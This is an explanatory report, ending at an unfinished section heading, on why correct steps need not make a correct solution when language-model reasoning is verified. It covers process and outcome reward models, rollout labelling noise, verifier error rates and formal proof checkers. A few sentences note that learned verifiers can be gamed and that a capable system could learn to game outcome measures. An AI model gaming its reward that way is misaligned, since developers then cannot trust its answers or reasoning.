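# Step-level and response-level reliability: why correct steps need not make a correct solution

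## Judging a step and judging a whole response

Language models solve many problems by writing out their work. Given a word problem, a model writes a few lines of calculation and then an answer. Given a programming task, it may read files, run commands and edit code before it stops. A *response* is everything the model writes for one problem. A reader can judge the response as a whole, for instance by comparing the final answer with a known one, or can check whether each step is right. The two judgements often agree, but a response can fail to solve the problem even when every step is correct, and it can reach the right answer through a wrong step. This matters most to people who train models, because they turn these judgements into the signal the model learns from.

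### Cutting a response into steps

A *step* is a unit of a response that a checker judges separately, such as a line, a paragraph or an action. Nothing in the text determines where a step ends. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, treated each line as a step, with the last line giving the final answer. *PDCR* (2026), on reasoning about images, lists three approaches. Developers can train the model to write explicit markers such as "Step 1:", cut where the model's own confidence shifts, or, most commonly, split the text with simple rules. *PRPO* (2026) cuts at the largest spikes in entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens (words or fragments of words). It keeps the cuts a minimum distance apart.

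When a model acts on something outside itself, a step is usually an action, such as a call to a search tool, and the checker has to assess more than its logic. In the document-search setting of *PRO-Step* (2026), for example, a logically sound step can still fail because the retrieved passages do not support it.

The percentage of correct steps depends on how a solution is divided into steps. If a model multiplies wrongly and then adds correctly, splitting the work into two lines gives one wrong step out of two, while putting it on a single line gives one wrong step out of one. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, list the definition of a step among the field's standing difficulties. To make sense of the next step, a checker normally needs the *prefix*, which is the problem together with the steps written so far.

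### Four responses to one problem

A primary-school textbook might contain the following problem. Mira buys 3 notebooks at £1.50 each and a pen for £3.50, and pays with a £10 note. How much change does she get? The correct answer is £2.

| Response | Calculation steps | Final answer | All steps correct? | Final answer correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × 1.50 = 4.50 for the notebooks; 4.50 + 3.50 = 8.00 in all; 10 − 8 = 2 | £2 | Yes | Yes |
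| B | 3 × 1.50 = 4.50 for the notebooks; 4.50 + 3.50 = 8.00 in all | £8 | Yes | No |
| C | 3 + 1.50 = 4.50 for the notebooks; 4.50 + 3.50 = 8.00 in all; 10 − 8 = 2 | £2 | No | Yes |
| D | 3 × 1.50 = 5.50 for the notebooks; 5.50 + 3.50 = 9.00 in all; 10 − 9 = 1 | £1 | No | No |

Response C wrongly adds the number of notebooks to the price of one, but it gets the right total because 3 + 1.50 happens to equal 3 × 1.50. Real models also reach correct answers through wrong steps. Uesato's team quotes a response about face masks that says "there are 2 days in a day" and still arrives at the right total.

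How Response B is classified depends on what counts as a step. Both of its calculations are correct and useful, but it omits the final subtraction and gives the £8 bill as the change. The table counts only the calculations as steps. A checker who also counted the answer line, and read it as claiming that Mira gets £8 back, would mark that line wrong and put B in the same class as D.

The phrase "correct response" is therefore ambiguous. If it means a correct final answer, A and C qualify. If it means a fully correct solution, one whose whole argument holds and which answers the question asked, only A does. Researchers use both meanings. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, labelled solutions by the final answer alone, and acknowledged that some of those marked correct would contain flawed reasoning. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in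 *Hard2Verify*, had mathematicians grade 200 responses to olympiad problems and counted a response as correct only if every step was. More than half of the steps written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout. This report uses the terms *correct final answer* and *fully correct solution* wherever the difference matters.

### Verifiers and reward models

A *verifier* is a person, a program or another model that judges a step or a response. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) defines a model verifier as a function that takes a problem and a solution and returns 1 or 0. That output is a *response verdict*. A *step verdict* applies to a single step, given its prefix. Programs can deliver either kind, for example by running tests on finished code or by checking each action against a declared format. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026)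 distinguishes such programmatic checks from learned verifiers, which need labelled steps to train on, predict correctness instead of establishing it, and can be gamed.

Two kinds of learned verifier are common in the literature. An *outcome reward model* predicts whether the whole response is correct, which usually means that its final answer is correct. A *process reward model* scores each step. In the notation of Liu's survey, p is the problem and τ₁ to τₙ are the steps. The outcome model computes one score r = R(p, τ₁, …, τₙ), while the process model computes a score rᵢ = R(p, τ₁, …, τᵢ) for every step i. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) summarizes the difference as two questions, "Does this answer end up correct?" and "Are the reasoning steps sound?"

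Although the formulas don't show it, many outcome reward models also produce a score at every step, or even at every token. They differ from process reward models in their training labels. For an outcome reward model, Cobbe's team sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each solution by its final answer, and trained the verifier to predict that label after every token. For a process reward model, Uesato's team asked people to mark the first major mistake in a solution, then labelled the steps before it correct and the rest incorrect. The calculation lines of response C have outcome labels 1, 1, 1 and process labels 0, 0, 0, while those of response B have outcome labels 0, 0 and process labels 1, 1.

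Training on different labels need not produce very different reward models, at least on easy material. Uesato and colleagues found that their outcome reward model, though trained on outcome labels, agreed with them on only 77% of steps and with the process labels on 85%. They suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for the model than working out the final answer, and warn that this may not hold outside school mathematics.

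### From verdicts to training signals

Developers turn verdicts into training signals in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, each response receives a number called a *reward*, and an update makes highly rewarded text more likely. The reward can arrive once, at the end, or step by step; *VeriGate* (2026) presents step feedback as a remedy for the sparseness of a single final reward. Developers can instead use a *preference pair*, which consists of two candidate responses to the same problem, or two candidate next steps from the same prefix, and a label for the better one. A common training objective for a reward model is to minimise −log σ(R(p, τ⁺) − R(p, τ⁻)), where τ⁺ is the preferred candidate, τ⁻ the rejected one, and σ the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. This loss falls as the preferred candidate's score rises relative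 to the other's, and it depends only on the difference between them, so a pair of bad responses trains the model as readily as a pair of good ones. Developers can also use pairs to train the response-writing model directly.

Someone still has to label which response is better. Choosing A over D is easy. Between B and C, a checker of final answers prefers C and a checker of steps prefers B, so the same pair trains the model in opposite directions depending on the checker.

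### Why researchers began to check steps

Developers were urged to check steps before there was good evidence that it worked. In 2022 Ought, which was then building the AI research assistant Elicit, argued that they should supervise how a system reasons because for many important tasks, such as long-range forecasting, nobody can wait for the outcome, and because a sufficiently capable system would learn to game any outcome measure. Later that year Uesato's team at DeepMind ran the first thorough comparison on a language task, using GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. Step supervision made almost no difference to final answers. A model trained to imitate worked solutions erred on 22.3% of problems, and one trained only on whether its answers were right erred on 23.5%, with far less labelling. But the model trained only on answers more often reached a right answer through faulty reasoning.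 The team cared about those cases because they are hard to catch. A tutoring program can easily discard solutions with wrong answers, but it would still show students a bad explanation that ends in the right one.

OpenAI's researchers, among them Hunter Lightman and Karl Cobbe, then moved to harder competition problems and collected some 800,000 human step labels. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) reported that a process reward model picked solutions with correct final answers more often than an outcome reward model did, and that its lead grew with the number of candidate solutions. Checking steps now seemed to help with getting the final answer right, too. Beyond mathematics, OpenAI hoped that process supervision would reduce logical mistakes, produce reasoning that people could follow and would endorse, and make models safer while improving their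 performance instead of reducing it. It also said that nobody knew how far the results would carry over to other domains.

### Two rates for a verifier

A verifier can reject something correct or accept something wrong, and a single accuracy figure mixes the two errors. Measuring reliability therefore requires two numbers. The *true positive rate* is the share of correct items that the verifier accepts, and the *true negative rate* is the share of wrong items that it rejects. Of the 1,860 steps in *Hard2Verify*, 1,080 are correct, so a verifier that approves every step has an accuracy of 58%, with a true positive rate of 100% and a true negative rate of zero. Some real verifiers come close to this. Pandit and colleagues report the arithmetic and harmonic means of the two rates, which imply that GPT-4.1 accepted about 98% of the correct steps and rejected only about 14% of the wrong ones.

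Verifiers can also fail in the opposite direction, by rejecting valid solutions. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write programs that check whether an AI agent has completed a task. All 19 models' programs were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. GPT-6-astra's programs, the best overall, rejected 94.6% of invalid solutions but accepted only 67.4% of valid ones. In the records that Yin's team analysed, most of the wrongful rejections came from programs that rejected every solution to their task. One program's list of permitted tools left out a harmless query, so it rejected all nine valid solutions it checked. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports that recognition of correct responses depends mainly on how hard the problem is, while detection of wrong ones depends on how capable the model that wrote them is.

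Each rate also needs a unit, which can be either steps, pooled from all responses, or whole responses, each counted once. If a verifier marks one step of a correct ten-step solution as wrong, it has judged nine of the ten steps correctly. But if one marked step is enough to reject a response, the verifier has rejected a correct solution. If a solution's only mistake is in step 4, and the verifier misses it but marks step 7 as wrong, both of those step verdicts are wrong but the response verdict is correct.

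Which of two verifiers is the better choice can depend on whether they will judge steps or whole responses. In Pandit's tests, the process reward model UniversalPRM-7B averaged 64% across the two rates on steps, ahead of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B at 56%. On whole responses, UniversalPRM-7B fell to 55% while the Qwen model rose to 67%.

All these figures depend on labels that are assumed to be correct. This is rarely a problem for numerical final answers, because a program can compare two numbers. Labeling steps took Pandit's annotators more than 500 hours, and their rules count any step derived from an earlier mistake as wrong, so the correct addition in response D would fail. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) avoids that case by recording only where the first error occurs, and notes that other researchers train process reward models to predict eventual success instead of correctness.

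## What a "correct step" label measures

Two careful annotators can agree on every fact about a line of working and still disagree on whether it is a correct step. For example, the addition in response D is done correctly but uses a wrong number. Researchers use at least five definitions of a correct step, often under the same name, and each supports different conclusions about the whole response.

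### One solution under five definitions

A bakery bakes 6 trays of 8 rolls, sells 30 rolls, and splits the rest equally between 2 shelters. Each shelter already has 5 bags of 4 rolls. How many rolls does each shelter have now? The correct answer is 29. Suppose a model writes these six steps and answers 34:

1. 6 × 8 = 48, so the bakery baked 48 rolls.
2. 48 is an even number.
3. 48 − 30 = 28, so 28 rolls are left.
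4. 28 ÷ 2 = 14, so each shelter gets 14 rolls.
5. 5 × 4 = 20, so each shelter already had 20 rolls.
6. 14 + 20 = 34, so each shelter now has 34 rolls.

The only mistake is in step 3, where the number of rolls left should be 18. The five definitions below are for step t of a response.

- A step is *locally valid* (vₜ = 1) if it follows from the problem and the earlier steps, taken as given.
- A step is *strictly correct* (sₜ = 1) if it is locally valid and every earlier step it relies on is strictly correct too.
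- The *first error* is one number for the whole response: the smallest t with vₜ = 0, or a marker such as −1 if no step fails.
- The *rollout* label estimates qₜ, the probability that a particular model, continuing from the first t steps, reaches the correct final answer.
- A step is *useful* (uₜ = 1) if it does work that a correct solution needs.

The rollout column in the table gives invented but plausible counts for a model that tries eight times from each point and sometimes corrects the bad subtraction.

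| Step | Locally valid? | Strictly correct? | First-error label | Successful rollouts | Useful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Correct | 8 of 8 | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Correct | 8 of 8 | No |
| 3 | No | No | First error | 3 of 8 | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | None | 1 of 8 | No |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | None | 1 of 8 | Yes |
| 6 | Yes | No | None | 0 of 8 | No |

Five of the six steps are locally valid and three are strictly correct. Another common rule passes a step if at least one rollout succeeds. Five steps pass under that rule too, but the one that fails is step 6 instead of step 3. Reporting that "83% of the steps are correct" is therefore incomplete without a definition of "correct".

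### Steps after a mistake

Local validity, strict correctness and the first-error label agree up to and including the first mistake. Every step before the first strictly incorrect one is correct, so that step can't have inherited its error and must be locally invalid. The three definitions differ only on later steps. Local validity separates the mistake from its consequences, which helps identify what the model got wrong. Strict correctness keeps a false conclusion such as "each shelter gets 14 rolls" from counting as correct.

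Many researchers avoid the choice by ignoring later steps. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) gives the example of a model that simplifies a logical expression and wrongly drops a pair of parentheses in step 2. Some later steps are sound for the altered expression, but the paper calls their ultimate correctness undefined and discards every step after the first wrong one. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes the convention that Uesato's team used, which marks every step after the first error as incorrect. That convention would mark step 5 of the bakery solution as incorrect, although nothing is wrong with the step and it doesn't use the bad subtraction.

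Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, reach the same labels by judging prefixes instead of steps. They set e(t) = 1 if the first t steps contain an error and 0 otherwise. Adding steps cannot remove an earlier error, so e(t + 1) ≥ e(t), and the labels switch from 0 to 1 at most once. The label at step 5 therefore shows only that there is an error somewhere in the first five steps, not whether step 5 itself is wrong.

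An annotation rule can also fall between local validity and strict correctness. In *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which tests reasoning about sound recordings, a step that only restates an earlier mistake can still count as correct, but one that uses the mistake to advance the argument counts as wrong. If a model claims to hear a dog bark that isn't there and later picks an answer on that basis, annotators mark the later step wrong and classify the error as one about what is in the recording rather than one of reasoning.

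A true step is not necessarily locally valid, because it may not follow from the steps before it. If the model had written "each shelter has 29 rolls" as step 2, the claim would have been true but unsupported. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) treats such cases as a separate class of error in symbolic logic, where a step can assign the right truth value while using a rule in the wrong direction or before its premises are available. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, found that some researchers require a step to follow from the earlier ones, while others require only that it not contradict them, a weaker test that the premature "29" passes.

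### How rollout labelling works

Human step labels are expensive, so many developers use a model to produce them indirectly. This procedure, called Monte Carlo estimation, requires only problems with known final answers.

1. Take a response and cut it into steps.
2. Give a language model, the *completer*, the problem and the first t steps.
3. Let the completer finish the solution N times, with random sampling so that the attempts differ. Each attempt is a rollout.
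4. Compare each rollout's final answer with the known one and count the matches, Kₜ.
5. Record either the *soft* label Kₜ/N, or the *hard* label, which is 1 if at least one rollout succeeded and 0 if none did.
6. Move on to the next prefix.

The label for step t depends entirely on what the completer does afterwards, and nobody checks whether the step itself is right. The method also takes many completions, such as 80 for a ten-step response with eight rollouts per step. Sun and colleagues reduce this work by searching for the first error instead of testing every prefix. If the completer fails from a midpoint, they look earlier, and otherwise they look later. They choose the starting point based on how hard the problem is. They report using 64% less computation than testing the steps in order.

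*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) notes that chance affects the labels, since repeating the same few rollouts can give a different Kₜ. The hard label is also biased. If the completer's true chance of success from a step is q, the step passes with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ. With eight rollouts, a step with a 10% chance of success passes 57% of the time. More rollouts make the soft label more accurate but the hard label more lenient, because almost any step passes with enough attempts. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) calls a passing step pseudo-positive if its true success rate is below a chosen threshold.

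The larger difficulty is that qₜ depends on both the step and the completer. If a completer always spotted the bad subtraction, it would succeed in all eight rollouts from step 3, and the wrong step would get a perfect score. The correct multiplication in step 1 would look wrong if the completer could not divide, because its rollouts would fail. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, object that a step's correctness should not depend on which model continues from it. They produced hard labels with seven completers from the Qwen2.5 family and compared them with human step labels. Agreement ranged from 61% to 67%, and size did not help much. A general model with 32 billion parameters reached 63%, while a mathematics model with 1.5 billion reached 66%.

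Part of this disagreement comes from completers that repair the mistake they were given. Xie's team had another model find successful rollouts that explicitly corrected the step under test, then counted those rollouts as failures for that step. With a 14-billion-parameter judge, agreement with the human labels rose for every completer, but only to between 67% and 71%. The filter cannot fix the label of a correct step whose rollouts all fail for some later reason.

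Sun and colleagues instead compare the success rate after step t with the success rate from the bare problem, and reject the step if the ratio is at or below 0.5. They weight rollouts by the probability the completer assigned them, but plain counts show the idea. If the completer solves the bare bakery problem in all eight attempts, the ratio at step 3 is 3/8, or 0.375, so the step is now correctly rejected. Their human experts chose the threshold after looking at a sample of human-labeled steps, and some steps that people had marked wrong still had a positive success rate.

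### What SCAN found about the noise

In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) examined where rollout labels go wrong. They used ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 mathematics responses in which people had marked the first error, and four open completers with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They ran eight rollouts per step, took the first step with no successful rollout as the predicted error, and compared it with the human mark. They also measured each completer's *self-confidence* on each problem, which is the share of 16 fresh attempts it got right.

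Ding's team called it under-estimation when the predicted error came before the real one. This happened mostly on problems the completer seldom solved, even from a correct start. They called it over-estimation when the predicted error came after the real one, or when the rollouts revealed no error in a flawed response. The completer had corrected the first mistake and failed only after more had accumulated. With the Qwen completers, over-estimation occurred mostly on problems that were easy for them, while with the Llama completers it was spread more evenly across difficulty levels. The bakery table shows over-estimation, with the predicted error at step 6 and the real one at step 3.

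With ordinary rollout labelling, 56.2% of samples were noisy for Llama-3.1-8B and 51.8% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. This labelling misses errors when the completer is too strong for a problem and marks correct steps as errors when it is too weak, so Ding's team recommend matching the completer to the problem's difficulty. Their method keeps problems that the completer usually solves and divides each step's success rate by the self-confidence, capping the result at 1. It uses these softer scores only for the predicted error and the two steps before it. The noisy share fell to 19.1% for Llama and 29.4% for Qwen.

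The bakery solution shows a limit of the repair. The labels for steps 4 and 5 would drop from 1 to 0.125, but step 3, the actual mistake, lies three steps before the predicted error and would keep its label of 1. SCAN also runs no rollouts on responses whose final answer is right, and treats all their steps as correct. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that errors in such responses go undetected, so response C's wrong addition would enter the training data as a correct step.

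Rollout labels, which are based on final answers, can still be useful for choosing among responses, as long as they aren't treated as judgements of the reasoning. Ding's team trained the SCAN process reward model on their cleaned rollout labels and compared it with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, whose training data also drew on step-by-step judgements by a stronger model. When picking the best of eight responses, both models averaged 70.1% correct final answers. The SCAN model was worse at finding the first error in ProcessBench, scoring 59.1 to the Qwen model's 73.5 on a scale that combines accuracy on responses with and without errors.

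### True steps that do no work

Step 2 of the bakery solution is true, and deleting it would change nothing. The annotation rules of *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) do not count such a step as an error, though they do count an irrelevant *false* statement. In *PRMBENCH*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) expect a verifier to detect redundancy, while acknowledging that it does not affect correctness. The open process reward models they tested in early 2025 averaged 50.5 on detecting redundancy, against 80.2 for people. Training a model to recognise mistakes does not necessarily teach it to flag a step that is correct but redundant.

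Lee and Hockenmaier call this criterion utility and describe two ways to measure it. One is to check whether the step belongs to a correct solution. Their example is the Game of 24, in which a player must make 24 from four numbers. Given 4, 5, 6 and 7, the move 5 + 7 = 12 is useful because 12 − 6 = 6 and 6 × 4 = 24. The move 6 × 7 = 42 is also correct arithmetic, but it is not useful because no combination of 42, 4 and 5 makes 24.

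The other measure is the chance of eventual success, which rollouts estimate, and it treats idle steps differently. The completer succeeds in eight attempts out of eight after step 2, as it did after step 1, so the idle step gets a full score. Only comparing the success rates before and after step 2 shows that it contributed nothing. This is why some reward schemes add a "process advantage" for improvement over the previous step, as *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) describes.

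### Steps that the model takes back

Many current models check their own work and change course partway through. Suppose the bakery response had continued:

7. 30 + 28 = 58, not 48, so step 3 was wrong and 18 rolls are left.
8. 18 ÷ 2 = 9 and 9 + 20 = 29, so each shelter now has 29 rolls.

The final answer is now right and the argument ends up supporting it, but the response still contains the false step 3, so a literal first-error rule marks it as flawed. Jia's prefix labels have the same effect, though their main definition sets self-correction aside. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) labels the mistake and the repair separately. A step that builds on an error is wrong, and a step that corrects the error or starts a sound new approach is right, so steps 3, 4 and 6 fail while 7 and 8 pass.

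The Outcome-based Process Verifier goes further. Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025) trained this model, in *OPV*, to find the first wrong step in a solution. Under its instructions, a step counts as correct if the response later revises it accurately, and only the last revision matters if there are several. A response may also try several approaches, provided that its conclusions are right and at least one approach is sound. The extended bakery response would therefore receive −1, which means no error.

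In practice the verifier would seldom receive step 3. A second model first rewrites the response as a short solution, leaving out failed attempts and assumptions that were overturned later in the response, so the verdict applies to the summary. This makes checking easier, but the summary can introduce gaps that weren't in the response. Wu's team examined 50 responses that the verifier had flagged based on the responses' own summaries, and two were sound solutions whose summaries had introduced gaps.

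Wu's human annotators followed a different rule, about errors that a reader *could* fix. They did not mark an imperfect step as wrong if it came before the first definite error and two or three sentences would repair it. *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of university-level proofs with the same two lead authors, does record such errors. Its annotators read the whole proof and distinguish a *fatal* error, which breaks the overall argument, from a *recoverable* one, which a minor correction would fix. They list the first fatal error and every recoverable error before it.

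One of their examples is a proof that, among closed curves enclosing a given area, the circle has the shortest perimeter. Step 5 mixes two conventions for the direction of a vector, which is a recoverable error. The fatal error is in step 9, which concludes that the circle is the minimum because it is the only candidate the calculation produced, without showing that a minimum exists. A first-error label would have marked step 5 and missed the reason the proof fails.

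"Recoverable" here means that someone could fix the error, whether or not the proof does. The two sets of rules can therefore give different verdicts on a single notation slip in an otherwise sound proof. Wu's annotators would let it pass. Kong's protocol withholds the label "fully correct", even though a recoverable error need not invalidate the argument under that protocol. Kong's rule preserves more information, since anyone who wants the lenient verdict can ignore the recoverable errors, but can't learn from the labels about slips that annotators didn't record. Verifiers have trouble with this boundary too. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.5 rejected 95 of the benchmark's valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, often about conventional omissions or harmless notation.

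Accepting retracted steps also means that a step can't be judged as soon as it appears. Under the Outcome-based Process Verifier's rule, whether step 3 passes depends on step 7. This is fine for grading finished responses, but a process reward model that guides a model during generation has to judge steps using only the text written so far.

### Which labels would settle the response verdict

Whether perfect step labels would be enough to judge the whole response depends on how "correct step" is defined and on what the response is being judged for.

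| Perfect labels | Is the solution fully correct? | Is the final answer correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Local validity, strict correctness or first error | Settled, if someone also checks that the response answers the question | Settled only when no step fails and the response answers the question |
| Rollout success | Not settled | Settled by the label after the last step |
| Usefulness | Not settled | Not settled |

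For responses without retractions, the first three kinds of label give the same information about the whole solution, because they agree on whether it contains a mistake. If there is no mistake, only an omission like response B's can still spoil the answer. If there is one, the solution is not fully correct, but the final answer may be right, as in response C. The annotators for *The Answer Is Not the Argument* therefore judged the final answer and the location of any error separately. When a response includes retractions, a failed step doesn't necessarily make the solution incorrect, so the labels need a rule like Wu's, based on whether the final argument still depends on that step.

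The last rollout label records whether the final answer matches the reference answer, because the response is complete and there is nothing left to sample. Earlier labels add nothing to that result, and none of them establishes that the reasoning was sound. Knowing whether each step is useful doesn't determine whether the answer is correct or the reasoning is sound either. Both calculations in response B are useful, but its answer is wrong, and a flawless solution can contain a remark that contributes nothing.

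Jia and colleagues had a related problem in training. They tried to learn prefix labels from response labels alone, using the highest error probability predicted for any prefix as the prediction for the whole response. Because the last prefix contains the entire response, the model learned to score only that one and gave the others a trivial score. They replaced the maximum with a weighted average that gives every prefix some influence. But their response labels record whether the final answer is correct, while their theory assumes the labels record whether any step is wrong, and Response C gets opposite labels under these two definitions.

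## When correct steps guarantee a correct solution

Checking every step can be enough to show that a whole solution is correct. Mathematicians rely on this whenever they accept a proof too long to take in at once. The guarantee follows from a short argument, but a real response can violate any of that argument's conditions.

### The argument by induction

Let P stand for the facts that the problem gives, and s₁ to sₙ for the steps of a response. Suppose that:

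- P is true;
- every step preserves truth, meaning that sₜ must be true if P and all the earlier steps are true;
- the last step, sₙ, is the claim that the problem asked for.

Correct steps guarantee a correct solution when the premises P are true, each step preserves truth, and the last step, sₙ, gives the solution. The first step relies only on P, so it is true. If steps s₁ to sₜ are true, then sₜ₊₁ is also true because it preserves truth. Repeating this argument shows that sₙ is true.

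Given this argument, it makes sense to check local validity. Someone checking step 40 can take the first 39 steps as given, because other checks cover them. But every check has to pass, because if one step fails, the argument no longer covers any later step that relies on it.

Some researchers use the result as a definition. *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines the correctness of a solution as the product of V(sᵢ | P, s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁) over all its steps, where V is 1 for a correct step and 0 for an incorrect one. The checking agent in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) likewise accepts a proof if and only if every step reaches a "verified" state. Neither rule explicitly requires the last step to be the claim asked for. Response B's two calculations would therefore give a product of 1, although its answer is wrong.

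### What the argument assumes

Spelled out for a real response and a real checker, the argument needs five conditions:

1. P states the problem faithfully. Otherwise the steps solve a different problem.
2. The checker can see every premise that a step uses.
3. Some step covers each thing that the solution has to establish, such as each case of a proof by cases.
4. The last line answers the question.
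5. Each check is exact, so a step passes only if it really follows.

One proof that n² + n is even for every whole number n has two cases. If n is even, both terms are even, so their sum is even. If n is odd, both terms are odd, so their sum is again even. A response that stops after the even case contains no invalid step, but it has proved only half of the claim. If it adds "so n² + n is always even", that line is invalid, and an exact checker will reject it. Missing cases and wrong endings therefore show up as ordinary step errors, provided that the response states its conclusion as a step and somebody checks that step. The annotation rules of Pandit and colleagues explicitly count a step as incorrect if the proof concludes without covering every case.

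The answer line needs to be checked like the steps, because it can contradict them. *SymStep* (2026) gives a logic puzzle in which a model correctly works out that Adam is the engineer, then lists him as the teacher in its final answer.

Premises can also go missing between parts of a long proof. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system of many AI agents for research mathematics, with an added verifier that reads the completed proof as one argument. Sections that look plausible separately can still fail together, for instance when one uses another's result under the wrong assumptions or when a definition changes between sections.

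It is hard to get a language model to check steps exactly. In *Right Is Not Enough*, V is 1 when the checking model finds no error from a fixed list. The model's instructions leave calculation errors off that list, on the grounds that other tools can often handle them. A product of 1 therefore means that the model found no listed error, which doesn't guarantee that every step preserves truth.

### A computation as a table

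The usual proof of the Cook–Levin theorem uses a version of this argument in which every check is small and exact. Cook showed in *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures* (1971) how to translate any problem in the class now known as NP into a question about a logical formula. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof of "yes". The proof of the theorem writes out a computation as a table and checks it in small pieces.

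The computer in the proof is a *Turing machine*, a simple mathematical model. It has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads one cell at a time, and an internal state. Given the state and the symbol under the head, fixed rules determine what the machine writes, where the head moves and which state comes next. A *configuration* consists of the full contents of the tape, the head's position and the state. Each row of the table is one configuration, with the state's letter just to the left of the cell the head is reading.

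MIT's *NP-Complete Problems and the Cook-Levin Theorem* lists four conditions for a table to record an accepting computation. Every cell holds exactly one symbol, the first row is the starting configuration for the input, each row leads to the next under the machine's rules, and the last row contains the accepting state. One move changes at most three neighbouring cells, so the third condition can be checked by examining every "window" two rows high and three columns wide instead of comparing whole rows. A window is *legal* if it is consistent with the machine's rules.

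The lecture proves this by induction. The first row is correct. If any later row did not follow from the row above it, at least one window across the first such pair of rows would be illegal. So if all the windows are legal, every row follows from the one before.

For example, take a machine that accepts a string of 1s if its length is even. It starts in state E, for "even so far". Each time it reads a 1, it moves right and switches between E and O, for "odd so far". When it reads a blank, written □, it stays put and changes to the accepting state A if it was in E, or to a rejecting state if it was in O. On the input 11, with # marking the edges, the table is:

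| Row | Col. 1 | Col. 2 | Col. 3 | Col. 4 | Col. 5 | Col. 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | # | E | 1 | 1 | □ | # |
| 2 | # | 1 | O | 1 | □ | # |
| 3 | # | 1 | 1 | E | □ | # |
| 4 | # | 1 | 1 | A | □ | # |

All 12 windows are legal. Suppose someone wrote E instead of O in row 2. The window over columns 3 to 5 would still be legal, with "1 1 □" above "E 1 □", because a head just outside the window could have moved in from the left in state E. UIC's *Lecture 5* (2025) allows for this by requiring only the middle column to stay the same when a window contains no state. The mistake would be caught because the windows overlap, and the one over columns 1 to 3 includes the same wrong cell. It would have "# E 1" above "# 1 E", which breaks the rule that reading a 1 switches the state.

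Now suppose that the record shows where the head is but not whether the state is E or O, and writes • for both. Here is a record for the input 1, which has odd length, so the machine should reject it:

| Row | Col. 1 | Col. 2 | Col. 3 | Col. 4 | Col. 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | # | • | 1 | □ | # |
| 2 | # | 1 | • | □ | # |
| 3 | # | 1 | A | □ | # |

A local checker can now test only whether *some* choice of states would make each window legal. The window between rows 1 and 2 passes because the head moves right from a 1 in either state. The window between rows 2 and 3 passes because the machine accepts if it reaches the blank in state E. The first row shows the right input and the last row accepts, so every check passes. But the record is false, because the machine starts in E, so it must be in O by row 2 and must reject. The checks miss this because no window shows both the starting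 state and the final move. A checker could find the error by working out the state row by row from the top, but that amounts to running the computation again.

Small local checks work in the full table because each row contains everything the next row depends on. A step in a written solution rarely contains everything the next step depends on, so a step verifier needs the whole prefix, and even the prefix can omit something that matters.

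### Formal proof checkers

Proof assistants such as Lean, which check proofs written in a formal language, come closest to meeting the five conditions for mathematics in general. Lean's core, the *kernel*, checks each inference mechanically against fixed logical rules. The finished proof has to refer to every hypothesis and earlier theorem it uses, which makes the premises visible. Lean also tracks the remaining goals and accepts a theorem only when the proof has met them all and established exactly the stated claim. A careful reader still checks which axioms a proof uses, since Lean lets people add new ones.

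Even here, a proof with only correct steps can be incomplete. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) translates students' written proofs into Lean and returns feedback in ordinary language, with a separate message for proofs in which every step passes but the argument is incomplete. *PROMISE* (2026) writes proofs for another proof assistant, Isabelle. When a step appears to finish a proof, the system reconstructs the full proof and accepts it only if Isabelle can build the whole file.

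Lean cannot check whether a formal statement matches what its author meant. For example, subtraction on Lean's natural numbers never goes below zero, so 10 − 12 equals 0. If someone formalizes "a £10 note covers the bill" as "10 − bill ≥ 0", Lean will accept a proof of that statement for any bill, including one of £12. The proof is correct, so a person has to notice that the statement is not the one intended.

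The same problem arises for individual steps. *FaithSieve* (2026) points out that if a response argues from a to b and then from b to c, a Lean proof that a implies c does not show that either step is valid. A strong automatic prover may reach c by a different route that avoids the response's mistake. That is good enough for someone who only wants to know whether c follows from a, but misleading for someone grading the response. LeanSide therefore lets students click on each step to read how the tool interpreted it. It also marks every assumption green, because users may introduce assumptions freely, so a student who assumes too much gets no warning on that line.

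A failed formal check is harder to interpret than a successful one. As *ProofGap* (2026) explains, the original argument may be wrong, the translation may have changed the goal, or the prover may have failed to find a proof that exists.

### How many examples a learned verifier needs

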